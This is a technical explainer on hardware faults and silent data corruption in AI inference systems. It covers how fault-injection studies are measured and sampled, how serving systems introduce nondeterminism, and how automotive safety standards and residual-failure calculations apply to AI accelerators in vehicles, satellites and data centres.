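Each term covers one type of instruction, where f is its share of the program, r is the rate at which particles corrupt its result, p is the chance that a corrupted result changes the output, and s is the number of instructions the GPU issues per clock cycle. The value of r comes from beam tests, and p comes from fault injection.

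Suppose half of a program's instructions are multiplications, with r = 40 FIT and p = 10%, and half are additions, with r = 10 FIT and p = 30%. At one instruction per cycle, the silent error rate is 0.5×40×0.1 + 0.5×10×0.3 = 3.5 FIT. Hari and colleagues' estimates for four scientific programs fell within the uncertainty of direct beam tests, although that uncertainty was large for at least one program. Like other beam-based estimates, theirs exclude errors from defective or ageing GPUs.

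### What the measures count

| Measure | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error rate | Wrong results without a warning, per fault or per hour | Crashes, and how serious each wrong result is |
| Architectural vulnerability factor | Chance that a fault in a hardware bit affects the result | How often such faults occur |
| Software or program vulnerability factor | Chance that an error in a value the program uses affects the result | Faults that disappear before they reach the program |
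| Parameter vulnerability factor | Chance that a corrupted weight leads to an incorrect output | Arithmetic errors, and how often weights become corrupted |
| Coverage | Share of errors that a protection detects or corrects | False alarms, and often how serious the missed errors are |
| Accuracy against bit error rate | Average score as more bits are wrong | Which error rate and layout a real chip has |
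| Accuracy against time since programming | Score of an analog chip as it ages | Errors before the first measurement |
| Overhead | Extra time, energy or chip area | How much protection the extra cost buys |

The same name can refer to different measures. Yang and colleagues include crashes and timeouts in their architectural vulnerability factor, while Tonetto and colleagues count only changes in the top-ranked class. "PVF" can mean either the program vulnerability factor or the parameter vulnerability factor that Meta introduced.

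Meta proposed its factor as a standard measure and tested it on DLRM, a model that recommends content. One random bit flip in the layers nearest the output led to an incorrect result in 0.4% of cases. With 128 flips, this rose to 40%, as expected if the flips act independently (1 − 0.996¹²⁸ ≈ 0.40). Meta describes the single-flip result as four wrong answers in every 1,000, which is true only if all 1,000 calculations have a flipped bit.

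The parameter vulnerability factor also depends on which outputs the user counts as incorrect and which faults the user injects, so two companies that report it may have measured different things. To compare parts of one model, an engineer must multiply each part's factor by its number of weights, because larger parts receive more random bit flips. DLRM's lookup tables, for example, had a low factor because each request uses few of their entries, but the tables are large and so receive more flips.

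A silent error rate needs a stated denominator. Suppose 1,000 faults cause 200 crashes and 20 silent errors. The silent error rate is 2% of all faults but 2.5% of the runs that finished. A run that crashes can't produce a wrong answer, so a protection that prevents crashes might raise the silent error rate even though it does no harm.

Coverage varies even more with the choice of denominator. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faults would spoil an answer and the rest are harmless, and that a check catches 80 of the harmful faults and 90 of the harmless ones. Its coverage is 17% of all faults but 80% of harmful ones. Huang and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of accuracy loss that a protection prevents, so their figure of 80–90% is not comparable with Khosla's detection of 76% of exponent flips. Meta reports that Dr. DNA, its method for finding unusual patterns of activations, detected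 95% of silent errors on average across ten models. That figure doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm on a healthy server.

For language models, the measured error rate can differ by a factor of more than 40 depending on whether an error means a changed answer or a wrong one. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's programming test, a flipped bit changed 13% of the answers but made only 0.29% wrong. A protection that prevented every harmless change and no harmful one would reduce the rate of changed answers by 98% and leave the rate of wrong answers unchanged. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that none of the earlier language-model studies they compared with their own reported how many of the changed answers became wrong.

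In beam tests, YOLOv1, an older object detector, made fewer silent errors with error-correcting codes on, but the share of those errors that changed the detected objects rose from 8% to 61%. The codes mainly removed errors that would not have changed the detections. Counting every changed number would therefore make the codes look more useful for this network than counting wrong detections would.

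Curves of accuracy against bit error rate have a different weakness, because researchers often test rates far above those of working hardware. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) acknowledges that its error rates are higher than those in the field and describes its experiments as stress tests. A network that survives more errors in such a test is more tolerant, but the advantage may be too small to notice at normal rates.

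On analog chips, the measured effect of drift depends on when the first measurement is taken. With a drift exponent of 0.05, a phase-change cell loses 23% of its conductance between 20 seconds and one hour after programming, and 15% of the remainder by the end of the first day. A study that takes its baseline after one hour would leave out the larger loss. Studies should also report whether the chip was recalibrated before each test.

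A mitigation's percentage overhead depends on what researchers compare it with. An extra circuit might add 10% to the area of a multiplier grid but only 1% to the whole chip. Extra running time also lowers reliability, because a program that takes three times as long is exposed to three times as many particle strikes per answer.

### How many faults are enough?

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 injected faults cause silent errors. The estimated rate p is 2%, and its 95% margin of error is about

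1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.9 percentage points

The true rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. If none of the 1,000 faults causes a silent error, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, where p is the true rate, and is still 5% when p is 0.3%. The result rules out rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

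Comparing two rates takes more trials than estimating one. If errors fall from 20 in 1,000 trials to 10 in 1,000 when a protection is added, the evidence that it works is weak, because the usual statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.07. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 2% to 1%, researchers would need to test about 2,300 faults with the protection and as many without it.

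Published margins of error often assume that the rate being measured is 50%, which gives the widest margin. On that assumption, Yang and colleagues' 3,000 faults per test give a margin of 2.35 percentage points at 99% confidence. If the true rate is 1%, the margin is about 0.5 points, which is still about half the rate.

These formulas also assume that the trials are independent. Ten faults injected while a model answers the same question may have similar effects, because some answers are much easier to disturb than others. If the correlation between such trials is 0.2, then 1,000 trials, ten on each of 100 questions, provide about as much information as 360 independent ones, and the margin in the first example rises from 0.9 to about 1.5 points.

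Wrong weights cause a similar problem. A researcher who tests ten faulty weights on 100 questions each has 1,000 answers but only ten faults. The most dangerous faults are flips of the top exponent bit, which make up about one in 16 random flips in a 16-bit weight, so there is a 52% chance that none of the ten is of this kind.

Researchers can reduce the number of trials by sampling more cleverly. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use the fact that flipping the same bit does little to some numbers and great damage to others. Their method has four steps:

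1. It records the values that normally occur in each layer.
2. For each bit position, it divides these values into ranges in which a flip causes a similar change.
3. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict.
4. It weights the failure rate of each range by how often the range normally occurs.

The last step prevents the extra sampling from distorting the result. Suppose 90% of values lie in a range where 0.1% of flips change the answer, and 10% lie in a range where 30% do. The true failure rate is 0.9×0.1% + 0.1×30%, or about 3.1%. Injecting equal numbers of faults into both ranges and taking a simple average would give about 15%.

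On ResNet8, a small image classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 faults to estimate failure rates to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, while an earlier method needed 740,354. Because ResNet8 is so small, Bires and colleagues could also try every possible activation fault in their test, and TreeFI's estimates were close to those results. The method assumes that each fault is a single bit flip in a 32-bit number, and more precise sampling does not make that assumption more realistic.

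### How averages hide severe faults

Very different kinds of harm can produce the same average score. Suppose a model normally scores 80%. If 10 of 1,000 faults reduce its score to zero and the others have no effect, the average is 79.2%. The average is also 79.2% if every fault lowers the score by 0.8 percentage points. In the first case the model needs protection against a few disastrous faults, whereas in the second it has a small, general loss of quality.

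The opposite can happen with perplexity, because it has no upper limit. If 99 runs have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 10,000, the average is about 110. Judged by that average, the model would seem nearly useless, although it worked normally in 99 of the 100 runs. One extreme run can also hide a small rise in all the others.

A study should therefore report how results vary across individual faults, for example by giving the median, the worst 1% and the share of faults that cause a collapse. If it averages scores over several tests, it should also report how they vary across tests, since the average can fall by only a few points while the model loses one ability entirely.

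### The choice of test

Image classification is quick and has a clear outcome, so it suits tests with millions of faults. But a classifier produces a single answer, so these tests can't measure how an early mistake affects the rest of a language model's output. Multiple-choice tests have the same limitation if the first generated token decides the score.

Perplexity covers every token in a text and can reveal small changes. Researchers normally calculate it by giving the model the correct earlier words each time, so the model never continues from its own mistakes. In mathematics and programming tests, the model does continue from its own mistakes, and its answers are easy to check. Agent tests come closest to real use, but each run takes longer and the agent's environment adds more variation, so researchers can usually test fewer faults.

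The required answer format can matter as much as the subject. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random (adding noise to weights, setting weights to zero, disabling neurons and removing layers), and three were compression methods. Each model then attempted 16 tasks in four formats: choosing an answer, writing it, writing it in JSON (a structured data format) and writing it twice in a template.

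They describe the ability that remains as

remaining ability = e^(−n·h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in that format. A remaining ability of 1 means no loss, and 0 means no better than guessing. Under random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as high for writing an answer as for choosing it, 2.5 times as high for JSON and 8 times as high for writing it twice. Damage that leaves 90% of the ability to choose the right answer would therefore leave about 85% for writing it, 77% for JSON and 43% for the double template.

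Much of the extra loss came from breaking the template rather than from missing knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the answers marked wrong in the double-template format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct information. In a function-calling test, 68% of the errors caused by damage were also format failures, similar to the malformed tool calls in Rubey and colleagues' agent tests. An agent can therefore choose the right action and still fail because of a misplaced bracket.

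The formula also corrects for guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on average on four-option questions, so a model whose score falls from 85% to 70% keeps (70 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 75%, of its accuracy above chance. If the same fall occurs on questions without options, the model keeps 70/85, or 82%.

Short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order regardless of the kind of damage. Within a model, the typical correlation between the failure orders under two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Tasks failed earlier if the undamaged model had only a small preference for the right answer, and models lost rare facts before common ones. A test set of easy, well-known facts would therefore make a model look more robust than a set of obscure ones.

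Wang and Bagci did not test bit flips. The noise they added is similar to programming error on an analog chip, but a flip in a top exponent bit can ruin all the tasks at once, leaving no order to observe. The pattern also did not hold reliably for long answers, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their expected position.

Their results also show why one random trial is not enough. When they applied the same kind and strength of random damage twice, a model's accuracy on a test typically differed by 11.7 percentage points between the two trials. A difference of a few points between two mitigations would be weak evidence that one is better if each had been tested in only one trial at that strength.

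### When answers change without a fault

Computers round the result of each floating-point calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In float16, the representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 after rounding, and adding a second 1 gives the same result. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 2,048 gives 2,050.

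Serving systems, the programs that run a language model for its users, often add numbers in different orders. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks, which can change the rest of the answer.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the choice of serving system matters. They ran five models on five serving systems and on a standard reference program, with the same weights, prompts and type of GPU. All runs used 16-bit numbers, processed one request at a time and always chose the most probable token.

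The largest difference was on school mathematics, where a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 78.3% with one system and 61.9% with another. The second system's answers differed from the reference program's on 27% of the questions. Most differences were much smaller. Qwen3 4B's scores on the same test varied by less than 0.4 points across all the systems.

Rounding explains only part of the range. Pape and colleagues also found differences in default settings, such as how a system adjusts token scores before choosing a token, which users can correct. The range is still wide enough to ruin a fault study that runs the clean model on one system and the faulty model on another. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one fault caused an average loss of about 2%, which the difference between systems could hide or greatly exaggerate.

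Using the same inference system throughout may not be enough to make scores comparable. In repeated runs of the mathematics, science and programming tests, Qwen3 4B's scores varied on vLLM but not on the other four systems. On a test of factual questions, its scores varied slightly on all five. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's test, grouping the requests differently changed almost as many programs as a flipped bit did, so researchers who let the grouping vary could mistake such changes for the effect of the fault.

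A well-controlled study can deal with this in four steps:

1. It fixes the GPU type, software version, number format, prompts and grouping of requests.
2. It runs the healthy model several times, with the injection tool attached but no fault, and measures how often answers change.
3. It repeats the same requests in the same groups with the fault.
4. It compares the answers question by question and reports the changes in both sets of runs.

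Processing one request at a time makes this easier, but busy servers usually process many together. A study of a real service could instead record which requests the server processed together and reuse those groups in every run.

Software bugs can also produce wrong answers without a warning. *Ekka* describes a debugging tool that compares a serving system with a trusted reference program, step by step, to find where their calculations first diverge. The tool found four previously unknown silent errors, which the systems' developers confirmed. Running the same software on another GPU helps distinguish a bug from a hardware defect, because usually only a bug will appear on both chips.

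### Is there a common benchmark for mitigations?

There seems to be no shared benchmark for mitigations, meaning a fixed set of models, tasks, faults and scoring rules for testing them. Researchers share fault-injection tools, and Meta's parameter vulnerability factor offers a common formula, but neither specifies which faults a mitigation must handle or how to balance missed errors against false alarms and overhead.

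Authors therefore usually choose their own criteria for comparing methods. *ReaLM*'s comparison table rates methods as high, medium or low in six categories and gives its own method the top rating in all of them. These ratings are the designers' view of the trade-offs and do not come from a common test. FT2's comparison is more informative because its developers tested their own versions of rival methods on the same models and faults.

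Without a common benchmark, two results are comparable only if the studies report enough detail for a reader to check that they measured the same thing:

| What to report | Details needed |
|---|---|
| Fault | Physical cause, location, number of wrong bits or values, and how long the error lasts |
| Injection | Tool, level, and the rule for choosing where and when the fault occurs |
| Hardware protection | Which memories and circuits have error correction or other checks |
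| Model and software | Model version, number format, GPU, serving system, settings and grouping of requests |
| Test | Questions, answer format, scoring rule and the score expected from guessing |
| Outcomes | Separate counts of unchanged, changed but acceptable, and wrong answers, and of crashes and timeouts |
| Baseline | Score and rate of changed answers without a fault, over repeated runs |
| Sample | Number of separate faults, questions and random patterns, with margins of error |
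| Severity | Median and worst results as well as the average |
| Protection | Definition of coverage, false alarm rate and accuracy on healthy hardware |
| Overhead | Measured time, energy and area, the baseline for each, and any retraining |
| Analog chips | Time since programming, temperature, number of chips and latest calibration |

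## When is an inference system reliable enough to deploy?

An inference system is reliable enough to deploy when its rate of harmful errors, with all protections in place, is below the limit for its use. For the most safety-critical electronics in cars, that limit is 10 failures per billion hours (10 FIT). Cloud operators set their own limits. In both cases, engineers estimate the error rate by combining a raw fault rate from field data or beam tests with laboratory figures for how often a fault does harm and how often a check detects it.

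### Calculating the residual failure rate

The basic calculation is

residual failure rate = raw fault rate × share of faults that would cause a harmful output × share of those that the protection misses

Here is an illustrative case for the AI accelerator in a car's computer:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Raw rate of passing faults | 1,000 FIT |
| Faults that would cause a dangerous output, such as a missed pedestrian | 2% |
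| Dangerous faults that the checks miss | 5% |
| Accelerator's part of the computer's 10 FIT limit | 2 FIT |

The residual rate is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 FIT, which is half the allowance. If a million cars each drove for 400 hours a year (also assumed), they would have 0.4 such failures a year in total. But the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the harmful share. In the tests by Tonetto and colleagues, two ways of injecting faults gave harmful shares that differed by a factor of more than five. If the true share were five times the assumed 2%, the residual rate would be 5 FIT and the accelerator would exceed its allowance.

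In a data centre, the main concern is a defective GPU that keeps making errors until someone removes it, so the calculation also needs the time it stays in service:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 10,000 |
| Rate at which each GPU develops a silent defect | 500 FIT |
| Requests per GPU per hour | 10,000 |
| Requests that a defective GPU computes wrongly | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong computations that cause a harmful answer | 5% |
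| Time until a defective GPU leaves service | 30 days |

About 44 GPUs become defective each year. Each one handles 7.2 million requests before it leaves service, computes 7,200 of them wrongly and gives 360 harmful answers. Together they give almost 16,000 harmful answers a year, or one for every 56 million requests.

Now suppose the operator adds a check that catches 80% of the harmful errors. If the software only repeats the flagged work, about 3,200 harmful answers a year remain. If the operator also withdraws a GPU after its third alarm, a defective GPU stays in service for about 7.5 hours and gives less than one uncaught harmful answer, on average. The yearly total falls to about 33.

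That last figure assumes the check misses a fifth of the errors on every defective GPU. If it misses every error on a fifth of the defective GPUs, those GPUs are never flagged, and about 3,200 harmful answers remain. The second case is plausible because some defects produce only errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

### How long a fault stays in the system

A temporary fault in a calculation usually spoils one request, whereas a wrong weight can spoil every request until the system reloads that weight. A permanently defective multiplier can also spoil many requests, and reloading the weights doesn't fix it.

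In their main tests of image classifiers for *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) kept each set of weight faults for 1,000 images but injected new activation faults for every image. In a separate test with one random bit flip per image, the classifier ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer on 1.8% of images with a weight fault and 1.3% with an activation fault. At these rates, a weight fault that lasted for 1,000 images would cause 18 wrong answers on average, while an activation fault, which affects only one image, would cause 0.013.

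The spread around the average of 18 is also large. Flips of the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of the wrong answers from weight faults, but only one random flip in 32 hits that bit. These figures imply that such a flip causes wrong answers on about 57% of images, while nearly all other flips do no harm. A car's software may be able to ignore one bad camera frame by comparing it with the frames before and after, but this is much less likely to work when most frames are wrong.

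Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, include persistence in the failure rate itself. They studied chips that check a robot arm's planned movements for collisions. These chips don't run neural networks, but they also reuse stored data for many calculations. The formula is

failure rate = number of stored bits × chance that a flip causes a missed collision × raw rate per bit × N

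where N is the number of calculations before the chip reloads its data. They set N to 3,600 because reloading at that interval adds no more than 1% to the power use.

One of their designs reloads its data for every calculation, so N is 1, and its failure rate is 0.1 FIT. A larger version has 256 times as many checking circuits and reuses its data. The formula gives it a rate of about 92,000 FIT, with persistence accounting for a factor of 3,600 of the increase. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, allows at most 10,000 FIT even at its least strict level. However, the formula counts every wrong decision, so a single fault can count as several failures.

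Reloading the weights at regular, short intervals reduces this exposure, because a random bit flip lasts for half an interval on average. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, that is 54,000 frames with hourly reloading and 900 frames with reloading every minute. But a car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres in the 30 seconds that 900 frames take, so it also needs a much faster check. Reloading also fails if the flipped bit is in the copy being reloaded.

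### What the vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Under it, engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) covers hardware, including measures of its design and the evaluation of random failures. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets:

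| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | At most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | At most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | At most 10 FIT |

The last column gives the maximum rate at which random hardware failures may create a hazard. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, systems at ASIL C and D must meet such targets, although the standard also allows another method that sorts failure rates into classes.

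The single-point fault metric measures how well the design handles faults that could cause harm on their own:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of uncovered faults that can cause harm alone ÷ rate of all safety-related faults)

The latent-fault metric covers faults that cause harm only when combined with another fault. Renesas, a chip maker, gives the example of a clock and the circuit that monitors it. If the monitor breaks, nothing happens at first, but a later fault in the clock goes unnoticed. In an AI accelerator, a broken checksum circuit would have the same effect.

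A chip can meet the failure-rate target and still miss the single-point target. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that one of its automotive communication chips has 19.08 FIT of safety-related faults, of which 3.67 FIT could cause a hazard. The 3.67 FIT is well below the 10 FIT target, but the single-point metric is only about 1 − 3.67/19.08, or 81%. The single-point target therefore prevents designers from relying on a low fault rate alone. A carmaker could still use such a chip in an ASIL D system if other parts of the system caught enough of the remaining faults.

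Proving these figures takes a lot of testing. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 requires extensive fault injection, and that whether a design complies often depends on its diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the safety mechanisms handle.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not a system's normal performance, so it doesn't cover a network that misses a pedestrian in fog while its chip works correctly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers such inadequate outputs, along with systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. It excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a cloud service that the car uses, but developers of such systems can use it as a reference.

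ISO/PAS 8800 deals mainly with how to argue that an AI system is safe. It covers the structure of that argument, the role of numerical targets, the analysis of training data and the collection of data from vehicles in use. It also covers regular re-evaluation of the argument, and new validation and approval after retraining. An annex in the August 2024 draft adapts the system and software parts of ISO 26262 to machine learning, but not the hardware part. The omission suggests that the hardware targets in the table apply to AI chips unchanged. ISO has marked both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, the latter in February 2026.

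### May natural masking count towards a safety target?

The vehicle calculation above depends heavily on the assumption that only 2% of faults are dangerous. The other 98% count as harmless because the circuits or the network mask them. If engineers treated every fault as dangerous, and the checks still missed 5%, the residual rate would be 50 FIT instead of 1. To reach the 2 FIT allowance, the checks would then have to catch 99.8% of all faults, rather than 90% of the dangerous 2%.

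Safety calculations already exclude some faults. Texas Instruments, for example, counts 0.23 of its chip's 19.31 FIT as irrelevant to safety. People disagree about whether a network's tolerance of errors, which depends on its weights and inputs, justifies excluding a much larger share.

The main argument for taking masking into account, where a fault leaves the answer unchanged, is how often it occurs in tests. In the tests by Geissler and colleagues, three image classifiers gave the right answer about 98% of the time despite a random bit flip. Designers who ignored masking would have to add protection against faults that rarely affect the answer.

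In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) apply this credit to a commercial chip design. They injected more than two million faults per network into a simulation of the circuits, and counted a silent error only when the network's final result changed. They tested two image classifiers and a speech recogniser, and assumed the memories had their own protection.

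They then worked out what ASIL D would allow:

1. The smallest version of the accelerator would take up 12% of the area of a car's main chip, so it gets 12% of the 10 FIT limit, or 1.2 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12, but its later figures match 1.2.)
2. One run of the network takes 0.3 milliseconds, or 8.3×10⁻⁸ hours.
3. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one silent error in 10¹⁶ runs.

Even excluding masked faults, all four versions of the accelerator missed the ASIL D limit, though they met the looser limit for ASIL B and C. To reach ASIL D, the smaller versions needed two copies of both the unit that directs data and the unit that decodes weights. Most of their other units needed only storage circuits that resist bit flips. These changes add 38% to the accelerator's area according to the paper's abstract and 53% according to its results, while duplicating everything would add more than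 100%.

The same study also provides evidence against relying on masking. The silent error rate varied significantly with the network, and the speech recogniser was the most vulnerable on every version. The network also affected how the circuits ranked by vulnerability. The unit that moves data in and out of memory could be more vulnerable than the activation unit with one classifier but not with another. Tyagi and colleagues warn that protection designed around a few applications may be inadequate for others. They also consider it an open question what should count as a silent error in a language model, so there is no agreed masking rate for language models.

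*Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) describes a system that rechecks only the most influential part of a network's calculations. In a small image classifier, rechecking about 5% of all multiplications caught every wrong classification that the injected faults caused. According to the paper, the threshold for choosing which neurons to check is specific to this test and should not be treated as universal across networks or accelerators.

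Masking rates measured with random single bit flips may not apply to a defective circuit that repeats an error for months. A lasting fault that is harmless with today's inputs may become harmful when the inputs change. A fault that spoils one camera frame in 1,000 is masked in 99.9% of frames, but at 30 frames a second it still produces a wrong result about every 33 seconds.

These studies leave room for engineers to take limited credit for a network's tolerance of transient faults. This is reasonable for a fixed combination of network, number format and chip if they test that combination with realistic inputs and assume the worst measured rate of harmful faults plus a margin. They should measure the rate again after retraining the network or moving it to another chip. For persistent faults, they should measure the share of faults that cause harm at least once while present, because the share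 of affected requests can make the risk look much smaller.

### Wrong answers and lost availability

A check that stops the system prevents a wrong answer but interrupts the service. If the checks in the vehicle example stop the computer for 30% of all faults (another assumed figure), the million cars would have 120 stops a year, compared with 0.4 undetected dangerous outputs. Most of those stops would be for faults that would have been harmless.

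Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the system does after it detects an error. Geissler and colleagues treat detected errors, such as infinities, as a loss of availability rather than safety. They assume the system can rerun the calculation in time or switch to a backup, such as another classifier or an emergency stop. Without either option, a car that loses its vision system on a motorway is in danger even though the vision system has produced no wrong answer.

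Wrong answers also differ in severity. Geissler and colleagues multiply the chance of each undetected or uncorrected fault by the severity of its effect. In a test with traffic-camera images, they counted a fault as critical if it made the network mistake a pedestrian for background, but not the reverse, which would only make a vehicle more cautious. Limiting activations to their normal range reduced critical and harmless mistakes by roughly the same proportion.

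### What vehicles, satellites and cloud services can afford

| Measure | Vehicle | Satellite | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated or lockstep hardware | Practical for the most critical circuits | Useful for critical tasks, but uses scarce power | Too expensive for most requests |
| Repeating a calculation | Only if the result still arrives in time | Practical when the task can wait | Easy, preferably on another machine |
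| Restart | Needs a backup in the meantime | Practical between tasks | Easy, because other machines take over |
| Regular reloading of weights | Cheap, but too slow as the only protection | Cheap if a clean copy is available | Cheap |
| Withdrawing a suspect machine | Only at a repair shop | Only if there is a spare on board | Routine |

Vehicles have the least time to react to faults. *PEEK* (2026), a design for safety-critical processors, repeats the work of a large processor core on smaller ones and compares the results. In tests, it detected more than 65% of injected faults, usually within 4 microseconds. Systems that meet ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, typically have milliseconds to respond. About 30% of the faults had no effect, for example because the program overwrote a wrong value before using it, and fewer than 2% caused a crash before they were detected.

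Cost is the other constraint, because carmakers and robot makers pay for extra circuits in every unit. Shah and colleagues estimate that error correction on all the memory in a large robot chip would raise the chip's cost from $59.90 to $70.00. Protecting only the data in which errors are most likely to cause a collision would raise it to $60.80 to meet the second of IEC 61508's four safety levels, or $63.60 to meet the third.

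Satellites are exposed to more radiation than computers on the ground, and usually nobody can repair them. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes an AI accelerator for satellites that can change its level of protection during use. The accelerator splits its grid of arithmetic circuits into two halves. For critical work, both halves do the same calculation at slightly different times, and the hardware recovers if the results differ. For less critical work, each half does its own calculation, which is faster. The accelerator always runs three copies of its control circuits, because an error in them could disrupt everything and they take up little area. A satellite could use the faster mode to sort photographs and the protected mode to avoid a collision.

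Cloud services have spare machines, so they lose little capacity by withdrawing a suspect one. In the data-centre example, if each of the 44 defective GPUs spent two weeks out of service, the fleet would lose 0.02% of its capacity. The operator could withdraw nine healthy GPUs by mistake for every defective one and still lose less than 0.2%. Sensitive checks with frequent false alarms are therefore more acceptable here than in a car, where each alarm may stop the vehicle. But a small operator with a single eight-GPU server loses an eighth of its capacity by withdrawing one GPU, and can't run any model that needs all eight.
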